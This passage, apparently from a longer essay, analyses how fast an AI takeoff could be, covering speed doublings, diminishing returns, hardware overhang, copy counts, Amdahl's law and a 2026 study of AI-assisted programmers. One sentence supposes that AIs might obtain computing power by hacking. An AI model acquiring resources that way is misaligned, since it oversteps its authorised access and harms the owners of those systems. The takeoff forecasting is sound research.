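How much that research would achieve depends on whether minds much better than ours are possible and whether people could work out how to build them. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, human-level minds run on fast computers but no superintelligence appears, because anyone at the human level can already think anything thinkable. Yudkowsky finds this implausible, since many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. He agrees that sped-up humans wouldn't be superintelligences, and notes that the dominant species on Earth is not the one with the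 fastest neurons. But he also thinks the twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mainly because people have had time to make discoveries that depend on earlier ones. For example, nobody could invent the transistor until someone else had discovered electricity.

When discoveries depend on earlier ones, faster researchers have an advantage over more researchers, because they could get through the sequence sooner while a larger team would have to wait for each result. Intel has not hired twice as many researchers to produce new chips twice as fast, and Yudkowsky infers that the company expects its largest gains to come from discoveries of this kind. He calculates that if people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, they would have made about 10^12 remarks in a row. A 2013 processor performs about a hundred times as many steps in a day. A processor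 step is far simpler than a remark, so the comparison shows how long a machine's chain of reasoning could be but is little evidence of how good the reasoning would be.

Walsh also argues that getting better at a task is not the same as getting better at improving, an objection that applies to human-level AI as well. His example is that deep learning had become much better at recognising speech without improving deep learning itself. That was true in 2016, but the example is out of date because AI systems now do some AI research. The distinction still matters, because an AI that runs experiments faster may or may not find better learning algorithms.

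### What longer thinking adds

A faster machine can finish the same thought sooner or do more thinking before a deadline. Hutter shows that the benefit depends on what else speeds up. If a simulated world speeds up along with everyone in it, its inhabitants notice nothing and decide no better than before. If only the mind speeds up, it can think more about each observation and should make better decisions. But new information then arrives more slowly from the mind's point of view, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much any mind can do with a given amount of information.

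How much extra thinking time can improve results depends on the problem. Many AI programs are anytime algorithms, which give better answers the longer they run. In tic-tac-toe, extra time soon stops helping, because perfect play is easy to find and no amount of intelligence can beat it. Perfect play also exists in chess, but no computer could work it out in practice, so a program can keep getting closer without reaching it. Hutter writes that on realistic learning problems, most algorithms level off before they reach the best possible result.

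In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues reported an experiment in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* in which they made a language model keep reasoning whenever it tried to stop. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for secondary-school students, rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems out of 30. The improvement levelled off by the sixth extension, and too many extensions could leave the model repeating itself.

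The Chinese company DeepSeek used extra computing differently. Its R1-Zero model answered each question 64 times and submitted the most common answer, which raised its score on the same examination from 71% to 86.7%. The first answer was worth 71 percentage points, and the other 63 together added about 16. These figures exaggerate the diminishing returns because a score can't exceed 100%. The extra answers cut the failure rate by a little more than half. Voting works only when the right answer is the most common one, so it doesn't help with problems the model can't solve at all.

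These results are for particular models on school mathematics, and they don't establish how much thinking for longer would help with open-ended research. They suggest that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing. Such diminishing returns would not necessarily stop a speed explosion. If every doubling of speed added the same small amount of ability, ability would still rise without limit in the four-year series, because each doubling takes less time than the last.

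If each gain in intelligence is sufficiently smaller than the last, the total gain stays bounded. Chalmers considers a case in which successive generations are 10%, 5% and 2.5% more intelligent than their predecessors. Even if this pattern continued forever, the total gain would be only about 21%. Walsh makes the same objection with an AI whose every improvement is half the size of the last, so its intelligence never exceeds twice its original level. The speed explosion involves the same arithmetic, except that the waiting times halve instead of the gains.

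Yampolskiy replies that diminishing gains can still add up to infinity, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + .... This is correct, but the series grows slowly, and its first ten terms add up to only 2.9. If gains followed this series and physics allowed only ten doublings of speed, the total gain would be less than three times the gain from the first doubling.

In his reply to commentators on *The Singularity*, Chalmers rejects the computer scientist Drew McDermott's version of the objection because his own argument requires every generation to improve by at least some fixed amount. This answers the charge that his reasoning is invalid, but whether real AIs could keep making improvements of a fixed size is an empirical question. Chalmers himself treats the assumption that they could as the most crucial in his argument.

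### One jump or faster growth

Faster minds might raise output once and leave its growth rate unchanged. Suppose an economy or a laboratory produces 100 units a year, and its output grows by 3% a year. If faster minds multiply output by ten once, it jumps to 1,000 units a year and then grows at 3% as before. If they multiply the growth rate by ten instead, output grows from 100 units at 30% a year.

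| Years after the change | Output after a tenfold jump | Output with tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,030 | 130 |
| 5 | 1,159 | 371 |
| 10 | 1,344 | 1,379 |
| 20 | 1,806 | 19,005 |

For most of the first ten years, the jump produces more. Over longer periods the growth rate matters far more, which is why economists care about the difference. A takeoff, however, concerns the first few years at most.

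The economist Robin Hanson (1998) argues in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that a technology could quickly switch the world to much faster growth only if it greatly raised the return on the worst investment project the world expects to fund. Such a technology would have to be useful almost everywhere. Faster thinking might transform research but would not meet this condition if it did little for the rest of the economy. Some past gains have been large but can't be repeated. A participant in the discussion of *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* gives the example of long-distance communication, which reached the speed of light many decades ago and can't get any faster.

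Yudkowsky answers that in a sense every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice. Growth has continued because new inventions kept replacing old ones as sources of improvement, and he sees no reason why this process should stop at the human level. The steam engine example only partly supports him, because a faster clock is a single invention, and other inventions would have to follow it for growth to stay high.

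Hanson expects machine minds to bring sustained faster growth, not just a single jump. Econlib (2008) quotes his forecast that, if the next transition resembles the arrival of farming and industry, growth will speed up by 60 to 250 times. He expects the world economy, which then doubled about every 15 years, to double every week to every month. (Speeding up a 15-year doubling by 60 to 250 times gives about three weeks to three months.) If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of the first clear signs, and in two more years it might grow a million-fold. Hanson bases this forecast on only two earlier transitions, and it concerns economic output, which could grow enormously before any single system became superintelligent.

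A single jump in speed could produce a fast takeoff if it were large enough, even if AIs never got any faster afterward. Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI is 50 years of human research away from superintelligence. If AIs think ten times faster than people and research speeds up by the same factor, they would reach superintelligence in five years. At a hundred times human speed they would need six months, and at a thousand times, 18 days. Everitt and colleagues cite Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might think up to a million times faster than a human, though no measured thinking speed comes close to that. At that speed, the research would take under half an hour.

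The calculation fails if research doesn't speed up as much as thinking does. Overcoming Bias' *Researcher Returns Diminish* describes a more extreme version, which Hanson attributes to others. In it, a million emulated researchers, each a hundred times as good as the average and running a million times faster, replace a thousand ordinary ones, and progress becomes a hundred billion times faster. Multiplying number, quality and speed in this way assumes that they are interchangeable and never yield diminishing returns.

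A speaker on the podcast Epoch After Hours discusses a more modest assumption from the economist Charles Jones's growth model, that the rate of progress might rise only with the square root of research input. A hundred billion times the input would then make progress about 316,000 times faster. The speaker doubts even this, because the model sets no limit on how many people can usefully work at once. Adding engineers to improve one assembly line can't keep speeding up progress forever. This objection applies less to making each researcher faster than to adding researchers, since faster researchers don't get in each other's way.

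### How short a takeoff speed allows

If all the assumptions of the speed explosion hold, and the first human-level AI thinks at human speed, the series of doublings takes four years. That is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition and a slow one by Gloor's. The first doubling takes two of those years, during which people would still have a chance to respond.

An AI that starts out faster finishes the series of doublings sooner. At ten times human speed, the first doubling takes about ten weeks and the whole series takes less than five months. At a hundred times human speed, the series takes about two weeks. For a takeoff of days or weeks, the AI would therefore have to be much faster than people from the beginning, because the feedback loop alone isn't enough.

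The series of doublings takes longer if each doubling is harder than the last. If each one needs h times as much machine time as the one before, it takes h/2 times as much calendar time, because the designers have become twice as fast. When the first doubling takes two years, the whole series takes 4/(2 − h) years, as long as h is less than 2.

| Work per doubling, compared with the last | Length of the series from human speed |
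|---|---|
| The same (h = 1) | 4 years |
| 14% more (h = 1.14) | 4.7 years |
| 50% more (h = 1.5) | 8 years |
| 90% more (h = 1.9) | 40 years |
| Twice as much (h = 2) | No end; each doubling takes two years |

The 14% in the table is the historical trend in chips, and it delays the end by only about eight months. This estimate assumes that extra work translates directly into extra time, and that the trend doesn't worsen as engineers approach physical limits. Once each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the loop stops accelerating, and a tenfold gain in speed takes between six and seven years.

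A physical limit would cap the AIs' speed but hardly change when they reached it. They would reach a limit of a thousand times human speed after almost four years, and one of eight times after three and a half. A stage of the design cycle that can't speed up would slow the process more, because every doubling would take at least as long as that stage. If new chips bring more parallel computing but no more speed, the series of doublings never starts.

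If faster thinking doesn't lead to better minds, the result is an AI that thinks like a person, only much faster. Bostrom would count that as a speed superintelligence, but by Chalmers's definition the speedup would not make it more intelligent. Society might be unable to respond to it under either definition. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik notes that people already can't keep up with stock-trading programs, which are far from superintelligent.

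## Spare computing power and the number of copies

If the first human-level AI thinks at human speed, the series of doublings takes four years. It takes much less if the computers that could run the AI fast, or run thousands of copies of it, already exist when the software arrives. This situation is usually called a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as one in which, by the time someone develops the software for powerful AI, people could divert enough existing hardware to run many such systems. If the software arrives before there is that much hardware, the first powerful AI is very expensive to run, and such systems stay rare for a while.

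The World Wide Web had an overhang of this kind. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes the Web's sudden growth to the computers that offices and homes already had, many of them with modems or network connections.

Writers use the term in several other ways. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that when its author asked friends what the term meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author considers this definition useless because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods. The length of a takeoff depends on how much computing power is available to run an AI compared with how much one copy needs.

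### Early and late arrivals

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from a forecast by several AI researchers that computing power beyond that of the human brain will become cheap within a few decades, that the software for human-level AI will follow within about two more decades, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. Critics usually dispute the second step, since people could have fast hardware without knowing how to program a mind. Shulman and Sandberg ask what follows if the critics are right.

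Sandberg (2010) points out in *Why early singularities are softer* that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, yet AI's intelligence had not grown nearly as much. He suspects that the bottleneck is a sequence of rare insights and slow experiments, in which researchers can't take the next step until they have the previous result.

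If he is wrong and hardware is the limit, researchers will build a human-level AI as soon as they can afford a big enough computer. The AI will take up most of that computer, leaving little room for copies, so a takeoff can begin only at about the pace of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If software is the limit, computers will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. Once researchers find them, existing machines can immediately run many copies of the AI, or a faster or bigger version.

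The number of copies that can run on the first day grows quickly with the program's delay. Suppose computing power doubles every two years. If the program arrives just when a supercomputer can run one copy at human speed, a new supercomputer can run two copies two years later. If the program arrives twenty years late, a supercomputer of that time can run 1,024 copies on the first day.

Sandberg concludes that an early takeoff would be gradual and a late one abrupt, and that it is hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and gradual. This is a problem for the view that AI is not urgent because it is far away. The longer the software takes to develop, the less time there may be to respond once it works.

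In a Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Gloor uses the argument to caution that AI research could stall for a long time and then lead to superintelligence with little warning. This could happen because a gain in software efficiency makes more difference on stronger hardware. Doubling a program's efficiency adds one copy on a machine that could run one, and 1,000 copies on a machine that could run 1,000. Gloor expects the change to be just as abrupt if AI research never succeeds on its own and somebody eventually emulates a brain instead. Sandberg would rather see emulation come early, while computers can barely run it. He points out that if neuroscience is the slowest part, emulation will also arrive with a hardware overhang.

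Salamon and Bostrom (2011) write in *The Intelligence Explosion* that people would keep buying computing power to run more copies of AIs until another copy produced less value than its computing power cost, unless the AIs obtained computers in some other way, such as hacking. So the overhang includes hardware already in use, such as chips used to recommend videos, if running AIs on it would pay better.

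### Whether the hardware would wait

Bostrom predicts a surge of funding once AI reaches human level. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik expects this surge to multiply hardware by ten, or perhaps by fifty in an arms race like the Cold War's. Fifty times the hardware would turn one human-level AI into fifty, which he doesn't find obviously important, because he expects the world to have far more than 10,000 human AI developers by then. He also thinks the surge would come before AI reaches human level, because companies and armies would be unlikely to wait to invest in an AI that was almost there.

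The point about timing is the stronger of the two, because the figure of fifty holds only if the project could run just one human-level AI to begin with. If it could run a million, the same surge would add 49 million. On timing, if weaker AIs are worth paying for, their owners will buy hardware for them and use it up as the programs improve, however long the last steps take. That makes a late and smooth takeoff coherent after all. A large overhang could build up only if AI were of little use until shortly before it matched people.

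In his summary, Sandberg also considered two ways to avoid a late, abrupt takeoff. People could remove the software limits early or slow Moore's law, though he doubted that anyone would want to slow it. Some people worried about AI later used the first option to argue for developing AI as fast as possible. They argued that if the most capable AI always needs nearly all the world's computing hardware, no breakthrough can suddenly release thousands of fast copies, and society has time to adapt.

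Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect intelligence to have threshold effects. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual but still too quick for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI that needed much of the world's computing power might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon led to a thousand AIs, each thinking thousands of times faster than people. They add that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the overhang in 2023 as a reason to move fast and then rushed to build far more computing hardware, which makes an overhang larger.

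As evidence that AI could become much more efficient, Yudkowsky and Soares note that a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb. The comparison is misleading because a data centre runs many copies of a model at once. If a 100-megawatt centre ran a million copies, each would use 100 watts, about the same as a person. This doesn't refute their main point that AI could become much more efficient. A comment on *Taboo "compute overhang"* describes a "post-AGI" overhang, the gap between what the first AGI gets out of its hardware and what it could get after improving its own algorithms. Using up all the chips early would not close that gap. Its size, and how fast an AI could close it, depend on software.

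By 2026 AI companies had little idle hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. The rest probably ran systems such as recommendation systems, image generators and smaller companies' language models. If OpenAI had taken over every AI chip in the world, it would have had seven to ten times as much computing power as before, which is at the bottom of Tomasik's range.

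Even this reserve is shrinking. OpenAI's computing power has been quadrupling every year, while the world's has been tripling. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power between them and both grow at OpenAI's rate, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Albergotti's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (2026) reports that leading developers were worried they had bought too little computing power. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold, though the demand figure comes from rough proxies. If capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, the fifty-fold increase Tomasik imagined would take a little over three years.

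### What a training run leaves behind

Chips are scarce and buyers are eager, which fits the hardware-limited case, where Sandberg expected little computing power to be left for copies. He assumed that the first human-level AI would nearly fill the computer it ran on. But developers now train their models, which takes far more computing power than running them. To finish training in a few months, a developer needs an enormous cluster of chips. One copy of the finished model needs only a tiny fraction of that cluster to write at human speed, so the same chips can run a great many copies once training ends. Yudkowsky and Soares use this as another reply to the case for racing.

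Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* contains most of the figures needed to estimate how many copies could run. The calculation below starts with a hypothetical training run, and each row adds an assumption to the ones above it.

| Assumption | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training takes 5 × 10^26 operations over 100 days | Illustrative | 5.8 × 10^19 operations a second |
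| The model needs 4 × 10^11 operations per token | Within Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, 1 to 6 × 10^11 | 145 million tokens a second |
| Each copy produces 10 tokens a second | Near Epoch AI's figure for human thinking, 380 words a minute | 14 million copies |
| Chips reach 40% of their peak in training, but 5% to 30% when they run the model | Illustrative for training; Epoch AI for running | 1.8 million to 11 million copies |
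| An hour of human work takes 100,000 to 1 million tokens | GPT-5 on software tasks | The work of 65,000 to 4 million people |

Chips fall short of their peak mostly because they have to wait for data. The cluster actually performed 5.8 × 10^19 operations a second in training, so that figure already allows for some waiting. If that was 40% of its peak, the peak would be about 1.4 × 10^20, and the lower utilisation when running the model applies to that peak. Long tasks are especially wasteful because each copy has to keep in memory what it has read and consult it for every new token. Epoch AI estimates that the newest Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens a second from a large open model if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000.

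The last row matters because a copy that writes as fast as a person thinks may still work more slowly. The figures come from tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. At 10 tokens a second, a copy would take between 3 and 28 hours to do an hour of human work. If the first human-level AI reaches that level only by reasoning at great length, the same cluster will do the work of fewer people.

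The result also depends on the assumption that running a human-level AI takes no more computing than running GPT-5. If it takes as much as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10^15 operations a second, the cluster can run only 58,000 copies at human speed, even before any further loss of utilisation. In general,

copies = training operations / (training time × operations per token × tokens per second for each copy)

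Larger training runs usually produce models that need more computation to run, which offsets some of the gain in the number of copies. If a training run uses a hundred times as many operations over the same 100 days, and the resulting model needs ten times as many operations per token, the training hardware can then run ten times as many copies.

A developer also has many chips besides those in its final training run. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, the cluster in the example has about 145,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, about twelve times as many. About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to research and training, and the rest to serving its models to users. OpenAI could use all of it to run new copies, but it would have to give up its revenue and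 its experiments.

Companies already run millions of copies at once. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, or 220 million a second. If each copy produces 10 tokens a second, that is 22 million copies, more than the training cluster in the example could run. Epoch AI also cites Google's claim that it handles 1.2 billion tokens a second. If about one in nine of those is output, Google's models produce about 130 million output tokens a second, equivalent to 13 million copies at the same speed.

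These copies haven't caused a takeoff because they can't do everything people can, but they show how one might start. Once a developer had a program that could do AI research as well as people, it could load that program onto the machines that were serving the old one. Nobody would have to build a factory, and the number of human-level researchers could go from zero to millions in days, provided the new program needed about as much computing power as the old one.

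### What more copies add

Sandberg doubts that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working for ten, although both groups put in 10,000 years of work. In the larger group, more people try the same thing without knowing it, and more of them wait for somebody else's result. Copies of one model may duplicate even more work than people do, since they have the same knowledge and habits. Waiting can also put a hard limit on how fast a project finishes, because by Amdahl's law, steps that must happen in sequence take just as long with 14 million copies as with a thousand.

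Tomasik accepts that computers may divide work better than people, since they are more uniform and communicate faster, but he expects some loss to remain. A simple way to express it is

speed-up = N^p

where N is how many times more workers there are, and p is 1 if no effort goes to waste and less than 1 otherwise. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include diminishing returns to parallel labour among the parameters of their model. With p at one half, the square-root assumption in Jones's growth model, fifty copies make research about seven times faster, while a single copy running fifty times faster might speed it up fifty-fold. Tomasik himself guesses that ten to fifty times more funding would make AI research at least ten times faster. Even at the fifty-fold end, that requires a p of about 0.6.

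Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million digital workers on tasks that AI can already do, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million. It also estimates that the leading AI developers together employ around 10,000 people. Suppose that all 7 million digital workers could do AI research as well as those employees, and that superintelligence is again 50 years of research away at the employees' pace. The workforce would then be about 700 times larger, and the length of the takeoff would depend on p.

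| p | Speed-up of research | Time for 50 years of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 times | 26 days |
| 0.7 | 98 times | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 26 times | 23 months |
| 0.3 | 7 times | 7 years |

The takeoff is shorter than Gloor's limit of a year only if p is above about 0.6, and even with no wasted effort it is longer than Bostrom's range of minutes to days. The distance of 50 years is arbitrary, and so is the assumption that it doesn't change as the work proceeds. The copies would also need some of the chips for experiments, and Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if the copies' ideas were no better than those of the best human researchers, it could make sense to run no copies at all.

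Figures from AI companies in 2026 show how hard it is to convert machine work into human work. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI estimates as about a million output tokens per employee per day. That is equivalent to four extra people per employee if a person thinks about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, but only between one-eighth and one and a quarter extra people based on the number of tokens GPT-5 needs for a day's work on METR's tasks.

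The need for human help also limits how many copies can work at once. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. If every eight-hour task took ten minutes of a person's attention, one person could keep 48 agents working, and 10,000 people could keep 480,000 working. A company with that many people and enough chips to run 7 million agents would have to leave most of the chips unused until the agents needed less help.

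Running fewer, faster copies would avoid much of the duplication. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at fifty times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. Those copies would do as much thinking as 50 million copies running at human speed. But if p is one half and research speeds up in proportion to thinking speed, the million fast copies would do research seven times as fast as the 50 million slow ones.

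However, running fewer copies doesn't make each one proportionally faster. A chip has to read the model from memory at every step, but one read can serve hundreds of copies at once. By Epoch AI's idealised formula for a rack of 72 chips, 869 copies sharing the rack would each produce about 770 tokens a second. A single copy with the whole rack to itself would produce about 1,150, only one and a half times as many.

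## Whether humans already share the speed of computers

The third premise of the hardware argument is that the gain in speed would be new. The main objection is that people have worked with fast computers for decades and use the fastest ones to design the next ones. If machine speed were enough to start an intelligence explosion, one should have started long ago.

Vinding sees no reason why further use of machines' advantages should bring more radical change than past use did. Machines surpassed people at arithmetic many decades ago, and computing power has grown exponentially since then, yet by his account economic growth has been fairly stable and has even declined a little.

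In a 2010 passage that Vinding quotes, Naam regards organisations that combine people and computers as already being superhuman intelligences. Besides Intel, his examples include Google, whose percentage growth in revenue, staff and servers had slowed. Naam concludes that an organisation can improve itself without growing ever faster, because other feedback loops slow its growth. Hanson makes a similar point in a passage that Tomasik quotes in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay. He argues that computers made chip engineers much "smarter" for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because chip design got harder at the same time.

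In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace calls human-level capability a moving target and argues that AI should be compared with people who have the best available tools, including other AI. An AI agent that made art in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with an image generator. Grace argues that the gap may be much smaller than a comparison with unaided people suggests, though she doesn't claim that people with tools would beat such agents.

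She is right about the comparison, so we can infer little from the ten-million-fold difference in speed between processors and neurons about what would change when human-level AI arrived. But people share a computer's speed only in the work they hand over to it. Any physiologist can now have a computer calculate in microseconds a nerve pulse that took eight hours to calculate in 1952, but the physiologist still decides which experiment to do next at the speed of a human brain.

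In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik questions whether the point at which AIs can understand and modify themselves is special. Programmers already understand their AIs' source code, and improving something far less intelligent than yourself is usually easier than improving an equal. If anything, he writes, AI should be exploding now. He considers the difference in clock speed a stronger argument for an explosion. Even if AIs needed many years of their own time to make progress, it could look very fast to everyone else. Human programmers can't fit years of thinking into a short period this way, however fast their computers are.

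### Human input and output rates

A person with a computer still has to read what is on the screen, decide what to do and type. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people do such things at about 10 bits a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so 10 bits is enough to pick one of 1,024 equally likely options. The calculation for an expert typist copying English text is

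2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, even though a keyboard has far more than two keys. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

The fingers don't seem to be what limits how fast people process information. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors inspect a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without seeing it. One record holder inspected the cube, which can be in any of 2^65 arrangements, in about 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second for perception alone. A champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second, and another who memorised binary digits for five minutes took in about 5 bits a second. Professional players of the video game StarCraft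 act at a rate of about 10 bits a second.

Other researchers dispute the figure. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei said that counting the unconscious signals in the nervous system would give a far higher rate, though he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight" (Zimmer, 2024). *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) puts the serial stage of human cognition at tens of bits a second. Zheng and Meister's own table lists 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, 39 for speech in 17 languages, and about 13 for listening to English. People can listen as fast as others normally talk, so much of the difference between the speech and listening rates must come from how researchers count the information.

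Whether the human rate is 10 or 50 bits a second hardly matters for the takeoff debate. A language model that produces 100 tokens a second writes about 375 bits a second, calculated by the method used for the typist. That is 8 to 13 times as fast as people read, so a user can't keep up with even one copy.

A better connection between brain and computer might not help much. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate counts only the distinctions that affect the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard. An implant that recorded far more brain signals would not necessarily let its user make more of these distinctions. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through such an implant may eventually be about as fast as making a phone call. But existing estimates rely on people's natural means of output and on fixed interfaces, so they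 don't rule out a better design.

A low rate also doesn't always make a person's work slow. An engineer can type one command and start a simulation that runs for a week. The effect depends on how often the work needs a person. AI Impacts acknowledges that using an ability of one's own mind is smoother than using a tool, but expects this to matter mainly for brief, unimportant tasks. Someone good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone can take the time to get out a calculator for a large financial decision. Grace thinks the same is probably true of large tasks such as advanced science, so that people with tools could do them about as well as AI agents.

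Research, though, consists of many short tasks. Suppose a project takes 2,000 hours, and a person spends one minute of each hour passing something to a tool and reading the result. Those minutes add up to 33 hours, less than 2% of the project. If machines do everything else a thousand times faster, that work takes 2 hours. The person's part still takes 33 hours, which is now 94% of the total, so the project as a whole is only 57 times faster.

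### Amdahl's law and the human share

Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from adding processors, also applies to people working with machines. Let p be the fraction of a job that machines take over, measured by the time it took people, and let s be how many times faster the machines do it. The human share is 1 − p, and the whole job speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The table shows the results for machines that are 10 and 1,000 times as fast as people. The last column applies the 1,000-fold speed to 50 years of research, the amount that earlier examples assumed was needed to reach superintelligence.

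| Part of the work machines do | Speed-up if machines are 10 times as fast | Speed-up if machines are 1,000 times as fast | Time for 50 years of research at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 25 years |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 | 10 years |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 5 years |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 6.6 months |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 5 weeks |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | 18 days |

If people still do a fifth of the work, replacing the machines with ones a hundred times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 5. If people do none of it, the same replacement makes the work a hundred times faster. Faster hardware therefore speeds up the work very little until people do almost none of it.

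This is also why past growth is weak evidence about takeoff. If computers had taken over 90% of the work of designing a chip, and did it instantly, chip design would be at most ten times faster than before. Vinding and Naam are right that the feedback loop between computers and their designers has not produced explosive growth, but Amdahl's law predicts this as long as humans still do part of the design work.

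The formula holds the job fixed, but real jobs change. Vinding expects that as machines take over old work, people will move to new work that machines can't do. If chip designers use the time they save to attempt more complicated chips, which also need more human decisions, the human share can grow back. This may have happened in Hanson's example, and it could continue for a long time. But it can continue only while there is important work that people can do and machines can't, and a human-level AI, by the demanding definition, would leave no such cognitive work.

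Vinding also doubts that human slowness is the main constraint even now. In much modern research, computers run simulations at full capacity while the researchers sleep and eat lunch, so progress is limited by the available computing power. Suppose an engineer works for 8 hours and a simulation then runs for the other 16. Replacing the engineer with an AI that takes almost no time shortens the cycle from 24 hours to 16, so the research goes only one and a half times as fast.

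How suddenly research speeds up depends on how the share of the work that people still do falls. If it falls in equal steps, from 20% to 15%, 10%, 5% and then zero, machines a thousand times as fast as people give speed-ups of about 5, 6.6, 9.9, 20 and 1,000. The last step increases the speed about fifty-fold, while the earlier steps together increase it about four-fold. If the share instead halves every year, the speed-up roughly doubles every year, with no sudden jump, until the share is so small that the machines' own speed becomes the limit. Amdahl's law can't be used to predict which of these will happen, because that depends on whether the last tasks are automated together or one at a time.

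### Programmers with AI

Software development is the best place to test this, because AI now writes a great deal of code and companies keep detailed records of who did what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the engineers' productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review before it is merged into the program.

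The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because the developers began using AI at different times, He and colleagues could compare the change in each one's output with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. They compared each developer with their own past because AI use was not randomly assigned and early adopters were already much more productive.

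The average number of pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for everything that affected the whole company in a given month, He and colleagues attribute a 46% increase to AI. Two other methods give estimates of roughly 14% to 18%, which are not statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. They also regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI, set no limit on spending for it and had many new projects.

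By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as the work of AI. If AI had taken over 90% of the job and done it almost instantly, output would have risen nearly ten-fold. By Amdahl's law, a doubling of output means that each pull request still took about half as much human time as before, if the AI's part took no time. The more cautious figure of 1.46 gives about two-thirds. These estimates are rough, because the typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61 and developers worked slightly more days. But they show that the share of code an AI writes can be a very poor measure of the share of the job it does.

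The company's spending on AI grew much faster than its output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Vinding has argued that chips running human-like minds might be no more useful than the same chips running simulations and design programs, because engineers already put their computers to the most productive uses they can find. This company's managers evidently thought automated programming was worth much more computing than they had been giving it. The study did not measure the value of the additional code.

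#### Where the human time went

Much of the remaining human work was review. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of developers reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. Reviewers did not read twice as fast; the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to about 84%.

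Pull requests labelled as AI work took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than the same developer's other pull requests that month, after adjusting for size. They received slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision. The delay suggests to He and colleagues that a bottleneck forms when writing speeds up and human reviewing does not. But the pull requests that developers gave to AI may also have differed in ways the data do not show.

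The company thus lowered the human share partly by having people check less. This caused no obvious damage. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. But these measures are coarse and could miss defects that take longer to appear or code that becomes harder to maintain. The gain in speed is real if automated review is good enough, but otherwise someone will have to spend the saved time on repairs later.

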